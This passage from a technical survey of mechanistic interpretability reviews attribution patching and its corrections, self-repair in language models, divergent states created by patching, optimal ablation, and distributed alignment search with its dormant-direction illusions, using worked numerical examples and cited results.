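Two methods from 2025 keep the three passes but change what the backward pass computes. RelP (relevance patching) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that divides an output score among the parts of a network that contributed to it. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists rules for each kind of layer, and most of these rules treat some nonlinear factor as a constant. For example, GELU, a common activation function in MLP layers, multiplies its input x by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on x, and the rule holds that number fixed. Near x = −0.75, where the function reaches its minimum, the true gradient is 0 but the coefficient is about 0.23, so the neuron keeps a nonzero score.

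On 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models, RelP's estimates correlated better with exact effects than plain attribution patching did, especially for the residual stream and MLP outputs. The most striking improvement was for the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, where the correlation rose from 0.006 to 0.956. These are the large activations for which Nanda had warned against plain gradients. However, the comparison covers only one task, with prompts from three templates. Correlation also ignores scale, so estimates that were all ten times too small could still have a correlation of 1. The rule for attention holds the attention weights constant, so estimates that use it leave out any effect that works by changing where a head attends, such as the effect of the S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit.

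GIM, by Edin and colleagues, changes the gradient of the softmax for a different reason. Attention weights sum to 1, so if a head attends equally to two tokens that carry the same information, lowering the score of one shifts weight to the other and the head's output stays the same. The gradient for each token is then close to zero, although the head needs at least one of them. GIM removes the part of the gradient that reflects this compensation.

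Whether this makes an estimate better depends on what the estimate is for. The exact effect of patching one of the two tokens is small, so a method that scores that token highly estimates the exact effect less accurately. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) later found that, for the five most important heads, GIM was significantly less accurate than plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. In GPT-2 small, it raised the error on indirect objects from 18% to 55%. But in a second comparison, on Pythia-410M, which was not limited to the top five heads, GIM lowered the error from 4.4% to 2.6%. Zhang and Wang suggest that GIM serves a different goal, finding edges that make a faithful circuit.

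### Correcting for the bend

Zhang and Wang also tried to calculate the error directly. They split it as in the worked example:

exact effect = gradient · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

The Hessian, H, is the table of second derivatives, which describe how the slope for each entry of the activation changes as each entry moves. The term δᵀHδ measures the curvature in the direction of the patch. The full table would be enormous, but the calculation needs only the product Hδ. A program can get this by computing the gradient, taking its dot product with δ, and differentiating the result in a second backward pass.

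The same term can be used to compute a reliability score, which is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. A high score is a warning sign. In the worked example the score is 2/2 = 1, so the correction is as large as the estimate. Zhang and Wang suggest screening all components with plain attribution patching and correcting only those whose score is above some threshold, such as 0.3.

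If the patch is large, the bend at the starting point may be a bad guide to the rest of the curve, so the method divides δ into several equal steps and recalculates the slope and the bend at each one. The table gives the main measure of error, which is the average error for the five heads with the largest exact effects, divided by the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
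|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, indirect object | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Pythia-410M, indirect object | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, indirect object | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, greater-than | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, factual recall | 53.2% | 50.5% | 48.7% |
| Pythia-410M, factual recall | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% |

On Pythia-410M, a single step more than doubled the error on indirect objects because it extrapolated the initial curvature too far. With five steps, the error was slightly lower than the plain method's.

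Such errors can leave an important head out of a circuit. In GPT-2 small, head L4H11 has the seventh-largest exact effect on the indirect-object task, 0.765. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th, so a researcher who kept the top 20 heads would have dropped it. Its reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the exact effect, but enough to move the head up to 12th and into the top 20.

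The results on factual recall are much worse, and more steps don't seem to fix them. In Gemma-2-2B, a single step cut the error for a typical head from 7.4% to 0.8%, but the error for the top five heads fell only from 51.7% to 43.2%. The two figures use different scales, but they suggest that the correction works least well on the heads that matter most. Moving one head at a time and averaging its gradient at ten points, which in theory approaches the exact effect, did no better, leaving an error of 63.9% on factual recall in Pythia-410M. On indirect objects in that model, going from 10 points to 35 raised the error from 17.3% to 18.5%. Zhang and Wang do not settle whether the score changes very abruptly along the way or the estimates and the exact measurements describe slightly different interventions.

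### Is the error local or downstream?

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and little from the curvature of the patched component. Across three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated (0.04). Using the local curvature to correct the estimates gave errors above 750%. They say this is why earlier remedies such as AtP\* were incomplete. Their own version of AtP\* reduced the error for heads in Pythia-410M by 34%, compared with 77% for the second-order correction. However, they tested it on head outputs, while Kramár and colleagues designed the main correction in AtP\* for queries and keys.

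A downstream explanation makes sense for attention heads, whose outputs have no activation function of their own, but the study's own results are evidence against it for MLP neurons. Patching a neuron just before its activation function has exactly the same effect as patching it just after, since the rest of the network receives the same value. Yet the typical error of attribution patching in Pythia-410M was 35.2% before the function and 4.3% after it, so most of that gap has to come from the function itself. The local correction that failed so badly is also a weak comparison, because its formula, ½f″(z)δ², leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects the score. For neurons, taking the gradient after the activation function, as Kramár and colleagues did, is a simple remedy that requires no extra computation.

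The residual stream had the largest typical error, 45.4%, compared with 4.1% for attention heads. This agrees with Nanda's original warning about large activations.

The reliability score is a rough guide. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large. The correction can also fail when the score correctly flags an estimate. In the saturated attention example, the second-order term is about −0.0023, five times the estimate, which gives a score of 5. The corrected estimate is still only −0.0027, while the exact effect is −0.5.

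Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for one step of the correction and ten for five steps, while an exact patch of one head takes a single forward pass. Correcting each head separately would therefore take more compute than the exact patch it replaces. The correction saves compute only if Hδ is computed for all heads at once, which takes 1.1 seconds per prompt in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.4 seconds for plain attribution patching. But the joint product includes interactions between heads, which an exact patch of a single head leaves out.

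### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

If exact patches are cheap one at a time, a researcher can also use a few of them to find out how wrong the other estimates are. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, developed this into a method called Guided-AP. It relies on the observation that the errors for different components on the same prompt tend to have the same sign. For a single prompt, the procedure is as follows:

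1. Estimate every component's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the components by the size of their estimates, divide the list into eight equal groups, and patch a few from each group exactly.
3. Take the median error in this sample and add it to the estimate of every component not yet measured.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact patches of the components with the largest estimates.

The median matters because a few components have very large errors. If five sampled errors were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median would be 0.02, a sensible correction for a typical component, while the mean would be 0.096, nearly five times as large.

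The researchers tested this on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements for a layer of 14,336 neurons. They compared Guided-AP with a baseline that used the same computing time to exactly patch the neurons with the largest estimates and left the other estimates unchanged. Guided-AP's average error was 17% lower on indirect objects, 20% lower on subject-verb agreement and 26% lower on factual recall. The method needed a representative sample. When the researchers took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates instead, the error on indirect objects nearly doubled.

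These gains are in the accuracy of the estimated effects. Both approaches already found nearly all of the ten neurons with the largest effects, so Guided-AP is most useful for measuring many small effects and less useful for finding the main parts of a circuit.

A second version uses earlier prompts to correct estimates on new ones. If attribution patching misestimates a head's effect in the same way on every prompt of a task, a researcher can measure the error on some prompts and correct the head's average effect on the rest. Zhang and colleagues tried this on attention heads in Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On factual recall, the correction reduced the error in the average effects by 75% to 79%, with no exact measurements on the new prompts. They project that, where the method helps, it saves enough computation to offset the initial measurements after 500 to 2,700 prompts.

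The same procedure raised the error by 52% on indirect objects in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers had used their measurements on the heads with the largest estimates on each prompt, and a head's error in those cases may not be typical of it. Researchers therefore need some exact measurements from the new prompts to know whether the correction reduced or increased the error.

### A model in which the estimates failed

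These remedies assume that the plain estimates are at least roughly informative. Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found a case where they were not. They studied π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, two models that control robots by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. To find where the instruction affects the movements, they altered it, for instance by changing "left" to "right" or deleting it, and patched the output of whole attention layers. The score was the difference between the model's predicted movement and a recorded demonstration.

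One study estimated effects with attribution patching, then measured the exact effects at some of the layers. The correlation between estimates and exact effects was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but 0.089 in π0.5, which is indistinguishable from zero. The estimates for π0.5 were generally too small, and some had the wrong sign. When the researchers reversed a direction in the instruction, the estimates at four layers were close to zero or slightly positive, while the exact effects were clearly negative. Leaving out these instructions raised the rank correlation only from 0.097 to 0.251.

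Some failure was to be expected because whole-layer outputs are large activations, but size alone can't explain the result, since the same kind of patch worked well in GR00T N1.7. The two models differ in several ways, including how the instruction reaches the part that plans movements, and the experiment doesn't show which difference matters. Someone who had validated attribution patching on GR00T N1.7 and then relied on it for π0.5 could not have detected the failure from the estimates alone.

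### Acting on high and low estimates

A high estimate is a good reason to patch a component exactly. Exact patching needs only one more run per prompt, so ruling out false positives takes little compute. Kramár and colleagues recommend checking components in order, starting with the highest estimate. Until a component is checked, its estimate shows only that the score is sensitive to small changes in the activation and that the activation differs between the two prompts. It does not show the effect of replacing the activation with the one from the other prompt. Once an exact patch confirms the effect, the estimate adds no evidence, and the conclusion has the same limits as one drawn from any other exact patch.

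A low estimate is a reason to check a component later, but it does not show that the component has no effect. The component may feed into a saturated softmax, have two effects that nearly cancel, or have a strongly curved effect like that of L4H11. Checking every low estimate would take as much computation as the original method, so Kramár and colleagues propose a check that needs less computation for the components that have not been measured. They patch many random groups of components and compare, for each component, the average effect of the groups that include it with the average effect of those that do not. A component with a large effect would make the two averages differ. They use the differences and their spread to calculate an upper limit on the effect of any missed component, at a confidence level such as 99%.

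The check assumes that the effects of components in a group roughly add up. When they do, a researcher can say how large an overlooked effect could be, which a list of low estimates alone does not show. But even a correct limit on single effects does not rule out an OR gate, where the model needs only one of two components, so changing either alone has little effect.

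## Self-repair and unnatural states: when a patch misleads, since 2023

An exact patch avoids the errors of gradient estimates, but its result can still mislead. The rest of the model may offset part of the patch's effect, a response researchers call self-repair. The patch may also put the model in a state that no prompt would produce, and the model's behavior in such a state is weaker evidence of how it works in ordinary runs.

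### A head that adds 3 and a measured effect of 1

Suppose an attention head adds 3 to a logit difference that totals 4. A researcher replaces the head's output with an uninformative one. Later heads then contribute 2 more than before, so the score falls only to 3 and the measured effect is 1. The head's direct effect is 3, the amount the score would have lost if every later component had kept its original output. Its total effect is 1, and self-repair accounts for the difference. (In the 2020 mediation studies, "direct effect" referred to an edit to the prompt. Here it refers to a component.)

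Researchers can measure the direct effect by path patching from the head straight to the output. They can also multiply the head's output by the matrix that produces the logits, which takes no extra run. Comparing the result with the total effect exposes the repair, but two different mechanisms could have caused it:

| Contribution to the score | Later heads are a backup | Later heads are a counterweight |
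|---|---|---|
| The head | +3 | +3 |
| Later heads, ordinary run | 0 | −2 |
| Everything else | +1 | +3 |
| **Score, ordinary run** | **4** | **4** |
| Later heads, after the head's removal | +2 | 0 |
| **Score after removing the head** | **3** | **3** |
| Score after removing the head and the later heads | 1 | 3 |

The direct effect is 3 and the total effect is 1 in both columns. With a backup, the head supplies 3 of the 4 points in an ordinary run, and the patch understates this. With a counterweight, later heads always cancel 2 of the head's 3 points, so its net contribution is 1 and the patch measures it correctly. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to check what the later heads contribute in the ordinary run, or remove them as well.

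The direct effect can't simply replace the total effect either. The S-inhibition heads in the indirect-object circuit act through other heads, so a measure that holds those heads fixed misses what the S-inhibition heads do.

### How much of the effect later layers restore

Wang and colleagues found the first clear case in that circuit, where eight backup heads take over when the name movers fail. They suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so that a network with backups performs better. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) looked for self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts.

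Ablating a layer should lower the leading answer's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, and by more if later layers depend on it. For most layers and prompts, the drop was smaller than the direct effect. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations of middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logits. Dropout is therefore not necessary for self-repair, though it may still contribute to it in GPT-2.

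Ablating a whole layer is a drastic change, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads, using ordinary training text and several families of models. They calculated:

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually partial but varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes removing a head that supported the right token raised that token's logit.

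Some of the repair requires no later head or MLP. Before a model converts its final vector into logits, it divides the vector by a factor proportional to its length, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller factor and the remaining contributions to the logits grow. Suppose the correct token's logit is 10, of which the head supplies 0.5. Removing the head leaves 9.5, but if the factor shrinks by about 2%, the logit becomes 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5.

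For one head in Pythia-160M, the factor shrank on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme percentages at 0 and 100 to get a usable average. Researchers can remove this part of the repair by holding the factor at its original value.

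### Backups or counterweights

Rushing and Nanda also found neurons in the last MLP layer that suppress the token an earlier head promotes, and suppress it less when the head is removed. A few neurons accounted for much of the repair, but which ones varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked in the top ten for self-repair on more than 16% of tokens. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single mechanism.

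Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does have one, and that it is the counterweight. A single ablation can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that always responds in proportion to its input, so they changed the input by degrees. Their task was to judge statements true or false, with each true statement paired with a false one. In each of four models, one or two MLP neurons carried just over half of the preference for the right verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to a series of doses, where +1 is the value on the statement itself, −1 the value on its partner, and 0 the midpoint. They then measured how much other parts of the model contributed to the verdict at each dose:

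contribution = constant + γ × dose

A backup's response would stay flat until the signal fell far enough, then rise, while a counterweight's would follow a straight line with a negative slope (γ). Of 81 downstream directions (single neurons or fixed combinations of them), 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three doses predicted the responses at two others well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. In the indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed a line, and all seven were counterweights.

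This is good evidence that much of the apparent repair is opposition that was there before the ablation. It is weaker evidence for a single mechanism, because the 81 directions all have weights that promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood, and other kinds of component may behave differently.

The dose scale also shows how crude an ordinary ablation can be. Suppose a core neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to 4 removes the difference between them. Setting it to 0 corresponds to a dose of −2, so zero ablation deletes the evidence for "true" and also inserts stronger evidence for "false" than the false statement provides. The counterweights then respond to that larger change.

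Opposition between components is common in ordinary runs. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote in five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2. The average cosine similarity between adjacent contributions was about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed the output, the next layer's contribution could shift to the same direction as the missing one, which would look like repair in a patching experiment. This can't explain every case of repair, since the pattern is absent from GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads.

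### Less repair in larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how self-repair changes with model size. They used the indirect-object task and zeroed the heads that attend to the right name and raise its logit. Their accounting splits the outcome exactly:

fall in score = direct effect removed − relaxed suppression − response of other components − normalisation

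The second term covers heads that normally lower the correct name's logit. In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest heads triggered 0.97 logits of self-repair. Weaker suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, other components for 0.51, and normalisation for the remaining 0.14.

They then compared six Pythia models at the point where the ablation had removed 0.5 logits of direct effect. The table gives the smallest and the largest.

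| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct effect removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Restored by the rest of the model | about 0.55 | about 0.12 |
| Change in score | about +0.05 | about −0.38 |
| Suppression in the ordinary run, as a share of the score | about 25% | about 5% |

Someone who relied on the total effect would conclude that these heads slightly hurt the smaller model, although they directly support the right answer in both models. The smaller model repairs itself more, partly because it has more suppression to relax. Models in the OPT family showed the same trend with size.

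This result is encouraging for researchers who patch larger models, but it covers only one task, and size is probably not the only factor. McGrath and colleagues found the 70% in a 7-billion-parameter model, by ablating whole layers on factual prompts.

Partial self-repair interferes less with finding important components than with measuring how large their effects are. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a component whose effect is 70% repaired still shows 30% of it, which is often large enough to notice. The search fails when repair is nearly complete, as in Pythia-410M, or when it varies so much between components that it changes their ranking.

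### States that no prompt produces

A patch can trigger self-repair, and it may also put the model in a state it could never otherwise reach. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call a state divergent if it lies outside the range that natural inputs produce.

Patching part of a vector can easily create such a state. Suppose the natural states for some class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but patching the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes avoid this problem. Copying a whole vector, such as a head's complete output, keeps that vector natural, but the patched run as a whole can still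 be unnatural.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence in Llama-based models for three interventions: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing a state with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of it, and swapping values along learned directions. In each case, the altered states were further from the natural ones than natural states were from each other. They stress that this divergence alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

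A deviation from the model's natural states is harmless when it doesn't affect the rest of the computation. If the next step multiplies the state h by a matrix W, and the deviation v satisfies Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh and nothing downstream changes. Whether a deviation is harmless can also depend on the claim being tested. A deviation that changes a middle layer but cancels out before the output doesn't affect a conclusion about the output, but it can make a conclusion about that middle layer wrong.

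The dangerous case is a patch that produces the expected answer by an unnatural route. Grant and colleagues built a small network to show this. Its state has four entries (a, b, c, d), which feed three units:

unit 1 = 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5

unit 2 = b − 0.5

unit 3 = a + b − c − d

The network sets negative values to zero and outputs class A if the units sum to more than zero. The patch adds the average difference between A states and B states, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to a B state.

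| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B, patched: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The patch turns both B states into A, as intended. But for the first, the change comes entirely from unit 3, which is never active on a natural input, and a researcher who looks only at the output can't detect this.

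A patch can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, the same patched state gives A until a separate context value passes 0.75, after which it gives a third class. Natural states never give that class while the context value is below 1. Grant and colleagues therefore advise researchers to report how far their patched states diverge and to repeat the patch in varied contexts.

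One remedy adds a penalty when training a method that learns which directions to swap. The penalty grows with the distance between the patched state and the average of natural states that have the intended properties. In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced divergence from natural states without lowering the method's accuracy. On synthetic data, a modified version cut the divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned directions transferred better to new classes.

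The penalty doesn't help with ordinary activation patching, which involves no training. A state close to the natural ones can also still activate a hidden route. The penalty's target is an average, which can itself be unnatural, and mean ablation carries the same risk. In the toy network, the average of the two A states is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which leaves all three units at zero, so the network doesn't classify it as A.

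### Removing information without inserting any

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which an ablation can reduce a model's performance. Deletion removes information that later components need, and only this effect reflects the ablated component's importance. Spoofing inserts misleading information, either by making the model process the prompt as a different one or by giving it an unfamiliar combination of information.

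To reduce spoofing, they replace the component's activation with the constant that does the least harm:

a\* = the value of a that minimises the average loss between the ablated model's output and the original output

The constant is found by gradient descent over many prompts. Because it carries no information about the particular prompt, substituting it removes as much information about that prompt as zero, mean or resample ablation does. Any extra harm from those methods must therefore come from spoofing.

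By this measure, spoofing accounts for most of the loss under the usual ablations. For the median component of GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Causal tracing also localized effects more sharply when Li and Janson corrupted the subject with an optimal constant instead of noise. In GPT-2 XL, restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while with noise no five-layer window recovered more than 20.2%. For windows centred on layers 15 to 23, average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the optimal constant.

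However, optimal ablation can select a constant that no prompt produces and that happens to help the model. It also leaves self-repair in place. It measures how well the model can perform without a component, so a head with a good backup will look unimportant.

### Why transplanted states work at all

Researchers who rely on patching have a reasonable reply to these doubts. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching between closely matched prompts partly because it tends to keep the model nearer its normal range than ablation does. Li and Janson's results support this. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 88.9% of the loss from patching in activations from a prompt with different names, so the matched prompt seems to add little spoofing. (The comparison is not exact, because a matched prompt also preserves some useful information about the original.)

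A patch also tends to change the answer in a specific way. If transplanted states merely confused the model, replacing one landmark's activations with another's should produce errors of all kinds, not the second landmark's city. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, offer an explanation. They propose that a state combines fillers, such as the word "actor", with roles, such as the subject of a sentence. Each filler and role has its own vector, and the state is approximately a linear transformation of:

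actor ⊗ subject + see ⊗ verb + chef ⊗ object

The symbol ⊗ stands for the outer product, a table of the products of every entry of one vector with every entry of the other. It distinguishes "the actor will see the chef" from "the chef will see the actor", which a plain sum of word vectors would not do. Replacing "actor" with "linguist" should change only the first term, by adding (linguist − actor) ⊗ subject to it.

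To test this, they gave models prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", where the right continuation is "actor". They patched in activations from a version of the prompt about a linguist, at every layer and token. They then repeated the experiment with activations built from the formula, which needs a real state from only one of the two prompts. The real and constructed patches had almost identical effects. In OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, the correlations were above 0.999 and the average differences were about 0.001 on the scoring scale.

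The formula fits the language models less closely, explaining more than 60% of the variation in their states at the full stop after a sentence. The constructed patches can still succeed because they keep one real state and predict only the difference, so anything the two prompts share cancels out.

This account is compatible with the geometric proof. Grant and colleagues show that swapping coordinates is safe when every value of one can occur with every value of the others. In Zhang and McCoy's sentences, almost any occupation can be the subject whatever the verb and object are, so exchanging one subject for another gives approximately the state of another ordinary sentence. Swapping a few individual neurons has no such guarantee, because a neuron need not correspond to a role. Patching on ordinary text has no such guarantee either, because the parts of a sentence constrain one another. Zhang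 and McCoy tested only sentences with a fixed structure, 77 occupations and five verbs.

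## Matching internal states to concepts people can read, since 2023

Zhang and McCoy could predict a patch's effect because they had a readable description of the state they were changing. Most patching results don't include such a description, and the size of an effect isn't enough to determine what the state represents. To show what a state represents, a researcher has to propose a meaning first, then test it with swaps that should produce a particular answer if the proposal is correct.

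### An algorithm, a map and a swap

Causal abstraction, the theory behind the interchange interventions of 2020 and 2021, makes this kind of test precise. It needs a readable algorithm with named variables, and a map that translates states of the network into values of those variables. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every input and every swap,

translation of (network after the swap) = algorithm after the translated swap

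A network rarely matches the algorithm exactly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a tiny network to show why the choice of map matters. It takes two inputs, p and q, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and should answer "true" only if both are true:

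h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

output = h₁ + h₂ − 1.8, where a positive output means "true"

A simple algorithm for this task stores p in one variable and q in another, then combines them with AND. If p is false and q is true, replacing the variable for p with its value from a run where both are true changes the algorithm's answer to "true". If h₁ is the network's version of that variable, replacing h₁ with its value from the same run should change the network's answer to "true" as well.

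| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p false, q true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| p true, q true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| First run, with h₁ from the second | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| First run, with y₁ from the second | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |

Replacing h₁ fails because each neuron mixes p with q. But the combination y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂ equals p, and y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂ equals q. y₁ and y₂ are h₁ and h₂ measured along axes rotated by 20 degrees. Swapping y₁ while keeping y₂ gives the predicted answer, so the network does implement the algorithm. The first test failed only because the algorithm's variables don't correspond to single neurons.

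### Learning which direction to swap

In a real model nobody knows the right axes in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for them by gradient descent:

1. Choose an algorithm, a layer of the network, and the number of dimensions that each variable may occupy.
2. Take two inputs, a base and a source. Work out the algorithm's answer to the base after one variable takes its value from the source.
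3. Run the network on both inputs and rotate the two states with a matrix R. Copy the chosen coordinates from the source's state into the base's, rotate back, and let the network finish.
4. Adjust R so that the output moves towards the algorithm's answer, leaving the network's weights alone.
5. Repeat for many pairs, then measure the interchange intervention accuracy.

A later version of DAS, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns how many dimensions to swap, which the original method leaves to trial and error. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) classifies DAS as a "what-then-where" method. The researcher first decides what the algorithm is and then searches for where the network carries it out, so DAS can't find an algorithm that nobody has thought of.

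Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that compares two pairs of objects and answers "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks each pair, stores the two results, and compares them. In the network's first layer, DAS found directions for the two results with an accuracy of 100%. A direct search over groups of whole neurons reached at most 60%, while guessing gives about 50%. An alternative algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the last step, never scored above 55%. That algorithm also answers every question correctly, so only a test of the network's intermediate states could reject it. The scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best of three runs and come from the same data used to train the rotation.

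DAS also changed the interpretation of the 2020 BERT experiment, in which random swaps had supported an entailment algorithm for only small groups of examples. With DAS, 256 dimensions at one token in the ninth layer of a BERT model behaved exactly like a variable for whether one word entails the other. But the researchers then learned a second rotation inside those dimensions, which split them into one part for each word's identity with 98% accuracy. They concluded that the state was a "data structure" holding the two words, from which later layers could work out the relation. In the equality network, the same attempt scored 51%, so there the state seems to hold the relation itself.

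A perfect score therefore shows that the later layers respond to a state as they would to the proposed variable, but not that the network has already computed that variable. This difference matters a lot when matching states to steps of reasoning, because "sitars and instruments" and "sitars are instruments" are different steps.

### A direction that works by a dormant route

DAS chooses a direction because swapping it changes the output as predicted. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that a direction can do this without carrying the variable in ordinary runs. Their example is a network that copies its input, x, to its output through three hidden units:

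hidden units = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3

Unit 3 passes the input to the output. Unit 1 also varies with the input but does not affect the output. Unit 2 is dormant: it could affect the output but is 0 for every input. An input of 1 gives the hidden state (1, 0, 1), and an input of 3 gives (3, 0, 3). Patching the first state from the second along the diagonal halfway between units 1 and 2 changes only the part of the state along that diagonal, giving (2, 1, 1). The output becomes 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, as if the input had been 3.

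The diagonal passes the usual test for carrying x, but unit 3, which normally delivers the signal, still has its old value. The patch has turned a difference that nothing downstream uses into a value of unit 2 that no input produces. This is one of the hidden routes that Grant and colleagues later described. Gradient descent makes such routes harder to avoid, because it searches for directions that work and nothing in its objective penalizes directions that use them.

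The MLP layers of a transformer offer plenty of room for such directions. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer, but they write into a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity have no effect on anything later. Makelov and colleagues looked at the signal in the indirect-object circuit for which name came first. MLP layer 8 lies between the S-inhibition heads, which write this signal, and the name movers, which read it. The original study of the circuit had found no significant role for that layer. The researchers used DAS to find one direction in that layer's neurons and one in the residual stream just after it, then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They also patched the part of each direction that later components can read. (For the residual stream, this means the part that the name movers can read.)

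| Patched activation | Fall in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of MLP layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Readable part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Readable part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

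A fall of 100% leaves the two names equally likely on average. Patching the direction in the MLP neurons removes almost half of the model's preference, although patching all the neurons slightly increases it. Most of the direction's effect also disappears when the part of it that later components can't read is removed. The direction in the residual stream passes both checks. It also has a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions, and the S-inhibition heads write to it. These connections are much better evidence that the direction has a meaning than the output alone, because they identify which components write the signal and which use it.

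Makelov and colleagues found the same illusion in factual recall. In GPT-2 XL, patching a single direction in an MLP layer could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, even where patching the whole layer had little effect. They also showed that a ROME edit is almost equivalent to an intervention on one such direction in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect later components, the edits failed completely. This could explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits succeed in layers where tracing finds little effect, since an edit can activate a dormant route through almost any MLP layer. The near-equivalence doesn't extend down to layer 18, where edits to this model worked best, so it's unclear whether edits there also rely on a dormant route.

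### What counts as an illusion

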